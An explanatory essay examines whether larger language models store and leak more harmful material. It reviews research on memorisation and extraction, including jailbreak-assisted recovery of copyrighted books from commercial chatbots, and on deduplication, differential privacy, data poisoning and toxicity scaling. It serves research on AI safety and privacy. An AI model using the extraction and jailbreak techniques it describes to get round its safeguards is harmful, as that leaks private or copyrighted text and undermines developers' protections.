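# Do larger language models have a bigger attack surface for harmful outputs?

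## What is the claim that larger models have a bigger attack surface?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Some researchers worry that larger models retain more private, toxic, false and dangerous material from the text they learned from, so that hostile or merely curious users can draw more of it out. In computer security terms, larger models would have a bigger attack surface. The phrase covers several claims, and people often mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for the rest.

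### How developers make a language model

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. A model's size is its number of parameters, which today usually runs to billions. Developers start with random values and train the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. To do this, it has to learn grammar, facts, styles and lines of argument. It also retains some specific passages that it can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation. The basic procedure treats a chemistry textbook and a conspiracy forum alike, as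 text to predict.

This stage produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since text on the web includes lists of questions. Developers train the model further to make it a usable assistant. Part of this is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful text. Safety training makes some outputs much less probable, but it does not remove the harmful material the model has learned.

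That leaves room for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grader (a person or another model).

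### What "attack surface" means in computer security

Security engineers used the term *attack surface* long before chatbots. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data.

For ordinary software, people can list those points. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, counted 20 kinds of opening in versions of Windows, among them open network sockets and enabled guest accounts. By that count, a default installation of Windows Server 2003 was much less exposed than its predecessors. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, thought a plain count misleading because some openings matter more than others, so they weighted each by the damage an attacker could do through it divided by the effort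 of gaining access to it. They also warned that a large attack surface means an attacker can probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more damage, not that there are many vulnerabilities.

The warning carries over to language models, but the method of counting entry points does not. A plain chat model has essentially one entry point, a text box that accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 to the power of 100, or about 10 to the power of 470, possible inputs just 100 tokens long, which is far too many to list. That number is the same for a small model and a large one with the same vocabulary. Extra parameters also add no entry points as a security engineer would count them, which is a problem for the claim. They might, however, increase the number of undesirable outputs the model could give. The useful meaning of attack surface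 for a language model is therefore those outputs, together with the inputs that could produce them.

The analogy strains in another place too. Howard and colleagues define vulnerabilities by subtraction. Take everything a system actually does, remove everything its designers intended, and look at the remainder:

Vulnerabilities = Behaviour(actual) − Behaviour(intended)

A programmer who limits an input to 512 characters knows exactly what should happen at the 513th, but no developer has a complete list of intended behaviours for a model that will discuss any subject in any style. Developers therefore can't identify the unintended behaviours by subtracting the intended ones from everything the model can do.

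The old definition fits training data fairly well. Manadhata and colleagues include in the attack surface any stored file that a system reads and an outsider can alter, and web text is a very large example. In data poisoning, someone places harmful examples in training data so that a model learns unwanted behaviour. Training on more text from unknown sources plausibly creates more openings for this, though they come from the data rather than the parameters.

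### Where the reasoning comes from

Much of the case for the claim appears in two papers written before ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that developers had begun to collect text faster than anyone could examine it. They used the term "documentation debt" for the resulting situation, in which a dataset has no record of its contents and is too large to document afterwards. Without that record, developers cannot study the data to correct known problems, let alone unknown ones. As an example, they cited other researchers who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in the training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

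They did not think filtering was enough. The makers of one large web dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but it also removes pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other, and it misses politely worded falsehoods. They did not think testing the finished model was enough either, because a test for bias finds only the biases the tester thought to look for, and automated toxicity scorers sometimes rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it names a minority. They proposed budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting no more text than that budget would cover.

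This is a good argument about training data, but Bender and colleagues spend barely a sentence extending it to large models. They write that the difficulty of knowing what is in the data scales with model size. That was roughly true in 2021 because developers were increasing the size of both datasets and models, though they could have increased one without the other.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly enough for developers to forecast as they scale it up, but that nobody can forecast which particular abilities will appear. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. A harmful ability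 might appear just as abruptly.

In a more harmful example, the researchers gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants from a Florida county, with 50 solved cases as examples, and had the models predict who would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for this, and the researchers think nobody should use them for it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program already used in US criminal justice. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants when the description mentioned race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The ability to make these biased predictions came with scale, and it went unnoticed until someone prompted the models to make them.

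They therefore think that developers may be unaware of most of what a model can do, and that "larger models tend to be harder to characterize than smaller ones". Outputs are also open-ended, so even a fixed request can produce something unforeseen. They also ran 1,000 prompts through models of different sizes and found that an automated toxicity score rose steadily with size, but said they did not know how human readers would perceive the difference.

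This evidence shows that large models have abilities their makers did not plan. It does not measure how hard models of each size are to characterise, so the comparison between large and small models rests on argument and example. One example is AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players soon steered it onto any topic they liked. The episode does not show that a much smaller model would have been harder to steer, though such a model would have had fewer abilities for players to find.

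### Size, data and capability

Bender and colleagues measure a model's size by its parameters and training data together. *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, a Communications of the ACM news article about tasks on which larger models do worse, also includes computing power. This common usage causes confusion, because model size is the number of parameters and the amount of training data is a separate quantity. Capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks, is a third quantity, and it can change while the other two stay the same.

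Developers have good reason to increase parameters, data and length of training together. Ganguli and colleagues compare them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because adding more of some gains little when there is too little of another. So when a study compares two off-the-shelf models and finds that the larger one behaves worse, the models usually differ in more than size.

However, model size, training data and capability do not always increase together. Among the models that Bender and colleagues list, BERT and RoBERTa are almost the same size, at 340 and 355 million parameters, but RoBERTa was trained on 161 gigabytes of text and BERT on 16. MegatronLM and T-NLG were trained on the same amount, 174 gigabytes, but T-NLG has twice the parameters. DistilBERT, a compressed relative of BERT, has 66 million parameters, and compressed models of this type keep most or all of the original's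 performance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the base-model stage and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. A new model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than last year's without being any larger. James Michaelov, a language researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM, asked for studies that separate the contributions of parameters and data. Such studies are needed to show whether size itself causes harmful outputs.

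### Four claims under one name

When people say that larger models have a bigger attack surface, they mean four things: larger models store more harmful material, they output it more easily, what they output is more harmful, and the material is harder to remove or block.

Memorisation grows with model size, which supports the claim about storage. But how much a model stores is separate from how easily that information can be extracted. A model can store a stranger's telephone number and refuse every request for it, while a small base model with no safety training may output the little it has memorised on the first request. Measured attack success rates show no single trend as models grow.

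Harmful outputs can differ in severity even when two models store the same information and it is equally easy to extract. For example, the same jailbreak might work on two models trained on the same documents. If the weaker model garbles the technical details, its answer is only a nuisance, while the stronger model's answer might work. Researchers use the term "hazardous knowledge" for information that would help someone cause serious harm, such as with weapons or cyberattacks. A capable model need not have memorised this information from a forbidden document, because it may be able to work out the answer from ordinary science. The harm is then severe even though the model had stored nothing that anyone would have thought to remove.

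Developers can try unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They can also add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how companies now combine several such measures to limit the damage when one fails. How well these measures work depends heavily on how the model is released. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A small open-weight model may therefore be harder to contain than a much larger one that stays on a company's servers.

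### Counting the harm

Outputs also differ in how much harm they do, but an attack success rate on its own gives them equal weight. In a single paragraph on harm and controversy, Ganguli and colleagues mention both Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that generated hateful language, and models that memorised private information. A user who coaxes a slur out of a chatbot and posts the screenshot embarrasses a company, while one who extracts someone's home address may be about to hurt that person. But Bender and colleagues are right that derogatory language also injures people who run into it unprepared, so the same slur can be merely embarrassing in a tester's log and harmful in a reply to a teenager.

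A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps them apart:

Expected harm = attempts × success rate × average severity

It resembles the security engineers' ratio of damage to effort, with the success rate representing ease of access. In a hypothetical case, users make 1,000 harmful attempts on each of two models, and severity is scored on an arbitrary scale.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Average severity | Expected harm |
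|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 20 |
| Large model | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 50 |

Attacks on the large model succeed a quarter as often as attacks on the smaller one, but cause two and a half times as much harm in total. To match the smaller model's total, the large model's developers would have to reduce the attack success rate to 0.2%. The formula has no separate term for what a model stores, because material it never outputs adds nothing to the total.

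The number of attempts is as questionable as the other two numbers. A more capable model attracts more users, including bad ones, so assuming equal attempts probably makes it look safer than it is. Attackers also retry. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone with a universal jailbreak needs far fewer. The average severity also doesn't show how harm is distributed across answers. The large model's five successes could be five answers of severity 10, or four trivial answers and one of severity 46, and a developer deciding whether to release the model would want to know which.

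## How much of its training text can a larger model reproduce?

The claim about storage is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers with a copy of the training data can give a model the beginning of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Larger models usually do this more often than smaller ones, but the difference depends heavily on which passages the researchers pick. A passage's popularity can matter more than the model's size.

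### Testing for exact copies

A passage is extractable if a model reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training document that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of "My phone number is".

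The researchers ran this test on GPT-Neo, a family of four open-weight models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of books, web pages and computer code. Testing the whole collection would have taken one graphics chip more than 30 years, so the researchers drew about 500,000 passages of up to 500 tokens. They grouped passages by how often each occurs in the Pile and took equal numbers from each group, because very few passages occur hundreds of times and a purely random sample would have missed nearly all of them. A model saw all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words) of each passage and had to supply the rest without error.

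The share of passages that a model completed rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points, so each doubling added a little under 6. The share also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and with the logarithm of the prompt's length. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

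A larger model might simply be better at guessing. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models of similar sizes, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of about the same size, and the larger GPT-2 models did barely better than the smaller ones. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences and stock phrases. GPT-Neo must therefore have retained most of its other correct completions from the Pile.

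However, the 19-point figure comes from a sample full of repeated text. On a random sample, the 6-billion-parameter model correctly completed 7% of 1,000-token passages and the 125-million-parameter model completed 4%. The larger model is 48 times the size of the smaller, so the gain was less than 2 points for each tenfold increase in size. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2%.

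The test also assumes that the person asking already has the preceding text, which an attacker usually does not, so extractability is a better measure of what a model has stored than of what an attacker could get out of it. An earlier attack on GPT-2 that didn't use the preceding text found only about 600 memorised passages from a 40-gigabyte dataset, although some of them contained people's contact details.

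### Why larger models memorise faster

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) tracked memorisation during training in models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It used a looser definition, counting a token as memorised if the model ranks it first when given the real text before it. Larger models needed fewer passes through a 103-million-token dataset to memorise 90% of it. After training moved on to other text, accuracy on an earlier batch fell and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models.

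The larger models had already memorised more before they began overfitting, which is when a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text, so overfitting alone does not explain the difference. Developers often choose different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, for models of different sizes, but the larger models memorised faster even at the same rate. Tirumala and colleagues offer no complete explanation. A plausible one is that when a model has more parameters, learning a new passage disturbs fewer of those that encode earlier passages. That would fit the results on forgetting, but they did not test it.

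They also found that a model memorized nouns and numbers well before verbs and adjectives, perhaps because nouns and numbers help to identify a particular passage. This is bad for privacy, since names, addresses and telephone numbers consist almost entirely of nouns and numbers.

Larger models also memorise a different mix of text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, which makes it easier to attribute differences to size. The paper sorts each model's memorised passages into those with many copies in the training data ("recited"), those that follow an obvious pattern such as counting ("reconstructed") and everything else ("recollected"). Recollected passages made up 4.49% of the memorised text in the 70-million-parameter model and 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The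 larger model had also memorised more in total, so the number of recollected passages rose by a larger factor than their share did.

For privacy, this shift probably matters more than the total. Someone's home address may appear on only two pages, while a standard software licence, which nobody minds a model reproducing, appears on thousands. Still, many of the recollected passages were variants of legal and religious texts, so they were less rare than the definition implies.

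### A jump at 70 billion parameters

Early studies tested only models that are small by current standards. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, used a supercomputer to test larger ones. They further trained Meta's open-weight Llama models, and a small relative called TinyLlama, on long Wikipedia articles. They trained the models on one group of 200 articles once, another four times and another six times, and left out a fourth group as a control. They counted an article as memorised if the model could reproduce its last 50 tokens exactly.

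After six passes over the articles, the models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised fewer than 1% of them on average, while two models with 70 billion parameters had memorised 47% and 67%. The 70-billion-parameter models had memorised about 5% after a single pass, which Singh and colleagues call "catastrophic memorization". They suspect that above some size a model will leak text it was trained on only once.

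Part of the jump comes from the scoring, because a test that requires 50 correct tokens in a row can make a steady improvement in recall look like a sudden new ability. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time will get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it will succeed about 60% of the time.

The "single pass" was probably not the models' first exposure to these articles, because Wikipedia was already in the original training data of the Llama 3.1 models. The 70-billion-parameter models could reproduce very few of the control articles, so they had not memorised such pages outright. But they may have learned partly memorised articles faster than new ones.

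The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, could already reproduce more than 10% of the control articles before the experiment began, which fits the idea that larger models retain more. But it memorised new articles more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models did. Singh and colleagues ran it only once and used the same training settings for every size, and they think those settings probably suited it badly.

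Training settings strongly affect how much a larger model memorises. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined fine-tuning, in which an organisation trains a finished model further on its own data. Their data included student essays with real names, email addresses and telephone numbers, and clinical cases with invented patient identifiers. When they stopped training at the point where the model did best on unseen examples, they found no consistent effect of size. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when every size used the same learning rate, but the least when they lowered its rate. On the clinical cases, larger models memorised more. When training continued past the best stopping point, larger models generally memorised more.

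This does not overturn the earlier findings, because most of these models had a billion parameters or fewer and the study did not cover the original training on web text. But it weakens any conclusion about model size from an experiment like Singh and colleagues', which used the same learning rate for every model.

In the fine-tuning study, factors other than size had clearer effects. Models memorised more of each record when there were fewer records and when the learning rate was higher. They also memorised rare, unpredictable details especially well. In one test, the answer to about 1% of the examples was a random four-digit number, which the model could learn only by memorising it. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly when they were mixed in with easier examples than when it trained on them alone. The easier examples kept the average score improving, so training went on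 longer and the model saw the numbers more times. A telephone number in an otherwise ordinary essay is likewise an unpredictable detail surrounded by easier text.

### How much a model can hold

No model could memorise everything, because its parameters can hold only so much information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or facts to learn, so the only way to predict them is to memorise them. The researchers then compared how many bits it takes to write the data down with and without the model's help:

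Memorised bits = bits needed without the model − bits needed with the model

With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token carries 11 bits, so a 64-token sequence carries 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the number of memorised bits rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so the ceiling was roughly proportional to model size. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the ceiling only slightly, from an average of 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

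At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times what the model can hold. Morris and colleagues put the same dataset at only about 7 terabytes, which would still be almost 2,000 times too much. Because the size on disk depends on how the text is encoded, capacity per token is a safer comparison:

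| Parameters | Training tokens | Total capacity | Capacity per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 GB | 0.002 bits |
| 80 billion | 15 trillion | 36 GB | 0.019 bits |
| 80 billion | 150 trillion | 36 GB | 0.002 bits |

A model with ten times the parameters can store ten times as much in total. If its developers also use ten times as much data, the model has no more capacity for the average passage than before. If they increase only the data, it has less. Morris and colleagues found the same pattern with real text, where memorisation of individual passages rose with the number of parameters and fell as the dataset grew. After they removed all duplicates, models trained on a large enough dataset completed passages from it about as often as passages that were not in the data.

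These figures extrapolate far beyond the models that Morris and colleagues used to measure capacity. Those models had at most 20 million parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model is at least 400 times larger. But even if the true capacity were several times higher, a model could not hold a compressed copy of the web.

A model can also memorize some texts much more fully than the average. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, so 3.6 gigabytes can hold the plain text of about 13,000 books of that length. A model needs most of its capacity for other things, but it has ample room for a few books that appear repeatedly in its training text.

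### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. Books3 is a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They gave each model a 50-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. They counted any probability of at least 0.1% as evidence of memorisation.

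Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 on average. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given just the opening words. The table gives the share of two books that each model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel whose author has sued Meta.

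| Model | Harry Potter, 1% or more | Harry Potter, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so the number of parameters cannot explain why one memorised so much more of Harry Potter. Meta trained them on different data, and the later model's data may have included the book, or long quotations from it, many more times. For *Sandman Slim*, the smallest of the three models has the highest figure in the last column. Larger models memorise more on average, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the pattern does not hold consistently for individual works.

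They also checked the method for false positives. Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, reproduced nothing from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates except famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible. The Llama models reproduced nothing distinctive from books published after their training ended.

All of these models simply continue text. Commercial chatbots have safety training and often filters that should stop them from reciting books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The best run for each recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text on direct request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak. The Claude run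 cost about $120 and the Gemini run less than $3.

Most of their experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers used different settings for each model and warn against ranking the models by the results. The results also can't show the effect of size, because the study has no parameter counts to compare. They do show that a model can retain a whole book after safety training. GPT-4.1 began refusing at the end of the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect how firmly it refuses more than how little it has memorised.

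The expected-harm formula in the previous section fits copyright poorly because it gives no weight to material that a model never outputs. Cooper and colleagues argue that a memorised book may legally count as a copy inside the model even if nobody can extract it. A German court accepted a version of this argument in a case against OpenAI, and the ruling is under appeal. Storage alone could be a legal problem for the developer of an open-weight model, who would be distributing that copy.

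### Removing duplicates

If models mostly memorise text that is repeated in their training data, deleting the repeats before training should reduce memorisation. Carlini and colleagues tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters that another team had trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. That team trained one model on the original collection and another on a version without any repeated string of 50 tokens. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original, the first model reproduced 3.6% and the second 1.2%.

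That threefold reduction is useful because, within the model families that Carlini and colleagues studied, larger models memorised two to five times as much as smaller ones. But deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. The researchers think that deduplication software fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes inevitably misses some near-copies, such as the same text with a different date or layout. The Pythia models that Prashanth and colleagues studied were also trained on a deduplicated dataset, and most of the text they memorised still had many copies.

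The result was more striking for OPT, another family of models trained on deduplicated data. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, despite being more than 500 times larger. But OPT's developers had also left out parts of the Pile and added text from elsewhere, so Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful preparation of the data had reduced memorisation or the model had learned different text.

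Deduplication takes a lot of computation, since finding every repeated string in 800 gigabytes is difficult. It probably reduces quality only slightly, because heavily repeated text is often poor text. A more serious limitation is that deduplication doesn't prevent a model from memorising a passage that appears only once. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported that models rarely memorised such passages, but noted that their models were comparatively small. If Singh and colleagues are right about what 70-billion-parameter models memorise in a single pass, deduplication will protect less as models grow.

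### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is meant for exactly those single passages. It is a mathematical guarantee that removing any one example from the training data would barely change the resulting model. In its simplest form, for any set of possible models:

Probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε is called the privacy budget. The smaller it is, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether the example was in its training data. To meet the guarantee, developers limit how much each example can change the parameters during training and add random noise to the updates.

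The guarantee covers examples one at a time, so it gives little protection against learning text that many examples repeat. If a telephone number appears on 500 pages, removing one page changes little, and the model can learn the number without breaking the guarantee. Deduplication works well on repeated text, so a developer would want to use both methods. Neither would stop a model from learning a dangerous fact that many documents state in different words.

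For years, differential privacy was impractical for serious language models. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters, as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy. The model was trained on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. The paper acknowledges that it is still less useful than models trained without differential privacy.

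One measure of that gap is factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size using FactScore, the percentage of claims in a generated text that a reference source supports. VaultGemma scored 43.2 against Gemma 3's 51.9 on one dataset, 39.5 against 50.4 on a science dataset and 22.0 against 26.6 on a third. The much older GPT-2 scored 39.1 on the science dataset. VaultGemma used data from an earlier generation of Gemma, so private training may not account for the whole difference.

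VaultGemma is also small enough that memorisation is already uncommon. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised fewer than 1% of the articles even after six passes. The guarantee would be far more useful at 70 billion parameters, but we can't tell from VaultGemma what trade-offs it would require at that size.

The trade-off was even worse in fine-tuning, where Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only by giving up most of the gains from fine-tuning. Some methods without a formal guarantee have smaller drawbacks. Singh and colleagues tested Goldfish loss, which leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the training objective so that the model has to guess them later. It cut memorisation of Wikipedia articles to about the level of the control group, even in the 70-billion-parameter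 models. But it barely helped with the private details in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' data, probably because one wrong guess spoils a 50-token copy, whereas a short name or number may contain no omitted tokens.

Their method splits the data in half and trains a reference model on one half and the main model on the other. During training, it penalises the main model for giving a token a much higher probability than the reference model does. Both models can learn how an address is normally written, but only one was trained on a particular person's address, so the penalty falls mainly on memorised details. This removed most of the memorisation with little loss of performance in models with up to 8 billion parameters. However, the main model learns directly from only half the data, and the researchers have not tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

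## Do larger models produce more toxic and false text?

A model that has memorised a hateful forum thread may never reproduce any of it in ordinary use, so researchers grade a large number of outputs to find out how often models produce toxic or false text. They have found that toxicity rises slightly with model size and levels off at a few billion parameters. Larger models used to repeat popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones, but changes in training have reversed that trend in several model families.

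### Measuring toxicity

The usual method for measuring toxicity comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half, and had each model complete the first half 25 times. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew equal numbers from four bands of toxicity instead of sampling at random. Perspective API, a widely used automatic scorer, then rated each completion from 0 to 1. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

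Researchers usually report one or more of these figures:

Average toxicity = mean score of all completions

Expected maximum toxicity = mean, over prompts, of the highest score among a prompt's completions

Toxicity probability = share of prompts with at least one completion that scores 0.5 or more

If 24 of a model's 25 completions score 0.05 and the other scores 0.9, the average is 0.084 and the maximum is 0.9. The average is closer to what a typical user sees, while the maximum is closer to what someone sees after retrying many times. The maximum tends to rise with the number of completions, so comparing maximums is only fair between models that generated the same number.

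### What the scorer gets wrong

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) checked Perspective's scores against human ratings. They point out that a score is the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is, so a text that scores 0.7 may be no nastier than one that scores 0.5. Perspective was also trained on comments from forums and news sites, while language models often produce other kinds of text. Gehman and colleagues had stopped each completion after 20 tokens, which often leaves too little context to judge and can cut a harmless word down to a swear word.

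As Bender and colleagues had warned, mentions of minorities cause many of the false alarms. The researchers trained one model on heavily filtered text, and 30.2% of its completions that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Dialect causes errors too. An ordinary model's toxicity probability was 0.72 when the prompts were tweets in African-American English and 0.59 when they were tweets in white-aligned English, but human raters found the two sets of completions about equally toxic.

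The scorer is still useful for comparing models that differ a lot. Across the models Welbl and colleagues tested, average scores mostly rose and fell with average human ratings. But after they applied strong measures against toxicity, most completions scoring above 0.75 were false alarms. Small score differences between two models with low toxicity therefore mean little. Human ratings are imperfect too, since the raters agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

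### Early comparisons

Gehman and colleagues found almost no difference in toxicity between the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-3, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters. After toxic prompts, both had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75. After non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 scored 0.51 and GPT-3 scored 0.52. The scores may be so close because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. GPT-1 is about the same size as the smallest GPT-2 but scored 0.58 after non-toxic prompts, possibly because the books in its training data contained a lot of toxic text.

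DeepMind researchers made a more careful comparison in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. They trained smaller models on the same text and ran all of them on a tenth of the *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences. They let completions run to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 completions, or over 25 samples when there was no prompt. The last two rows show models trained on other data.

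| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher family, 44 million | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Gopher family, 1.4 billion | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Gopher family, 7.1 billion | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Trained on C4, 1.4 billion | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.92 |

Toxicity shows no clear upward trend with size within the Gopher family, even though the largest model has over 6,000 times the parameters of the smallest. Among three models of nearly equal size trained on different text, toxicity without a prompt ranges from 0.12 to 0.42. The DeepMind researchers concluded that training data probably matters more than scale.

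They did find that, on average, larger models matched the toxicity of the prompt more closely, so a toxic prompt drew a more toxic reply. This effect levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. It probably doesn't show in the table because even the smallest model produced at least one toxic completion for 85% of toxic prompts, which left little room for an increase.

Matching the prompt can also reduce toxicity. When the researchers put instructions to be respectful and polite before each conversation, toxicity no longer rose with model size. From 117 million parameters upwards, it tended to fall slightly, except after the most toxic questions. Larger models may follow such instructions better. They were also better at recognising toxicity. Given 20 labelled examples, Gopher ranked a toxic comment above a non-toxic one about 76% of the time, while the smaller models did no better than chance.

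Stereotyping did not consistently rise or fall with model size. One test measured how strongly each model linked occupations with men or women. The link weakened slightly in larger models when the test sentence used the word "was", but not when it used "is", so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Sixty-two models

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, with 62 models and prompts in 17 languages. The prompts averaged about 400 tokens, compared with about 12 in the older set, and they took ten completions for each prompt. Among base models, the correlation between parameter count and toxicity was 0.015, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Size therefore accounted for about 0.02% of the variation in toxicity (the square of the correlation). The correlation was statistically significant, but with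 this many completions even a negligible relationship can be.

Comparing unrelated models can hide or exaggerate the effect of size, though. Developers of large models might filter their data more carefully, which would cancel out any increase due to size, or they might collect more unfiltered web text, which would make size look worse than it is. The models of nearly equal size in the Gopher study show how much the data can change the result. A fairer test would compare different sizes within one family trained on the same data, such as Pythia from the memorisation studies.

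On the English prompts, the toxicity of the Pythia models rose with size and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues measured the differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Models with a billion parameters or more differed from the 70-million-parameter model by a d of at least 0.3, a modest effect. The 2.8-billion and 12-billion models differed by at most 0.1. Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic text is so rare in the training data that only a sufficiently large model learns to imitate it.

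Pythia is only one family, and its largest model has 12 billion parameters. But Gopher's developers used different data, trained models with up to 280 billion parameters, and also saw the effect level off. A developer who replaces a 100-million-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one should therefore expect somewhat more toxic text before safety training. These results give little reason to expect a further rise in toxicity from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

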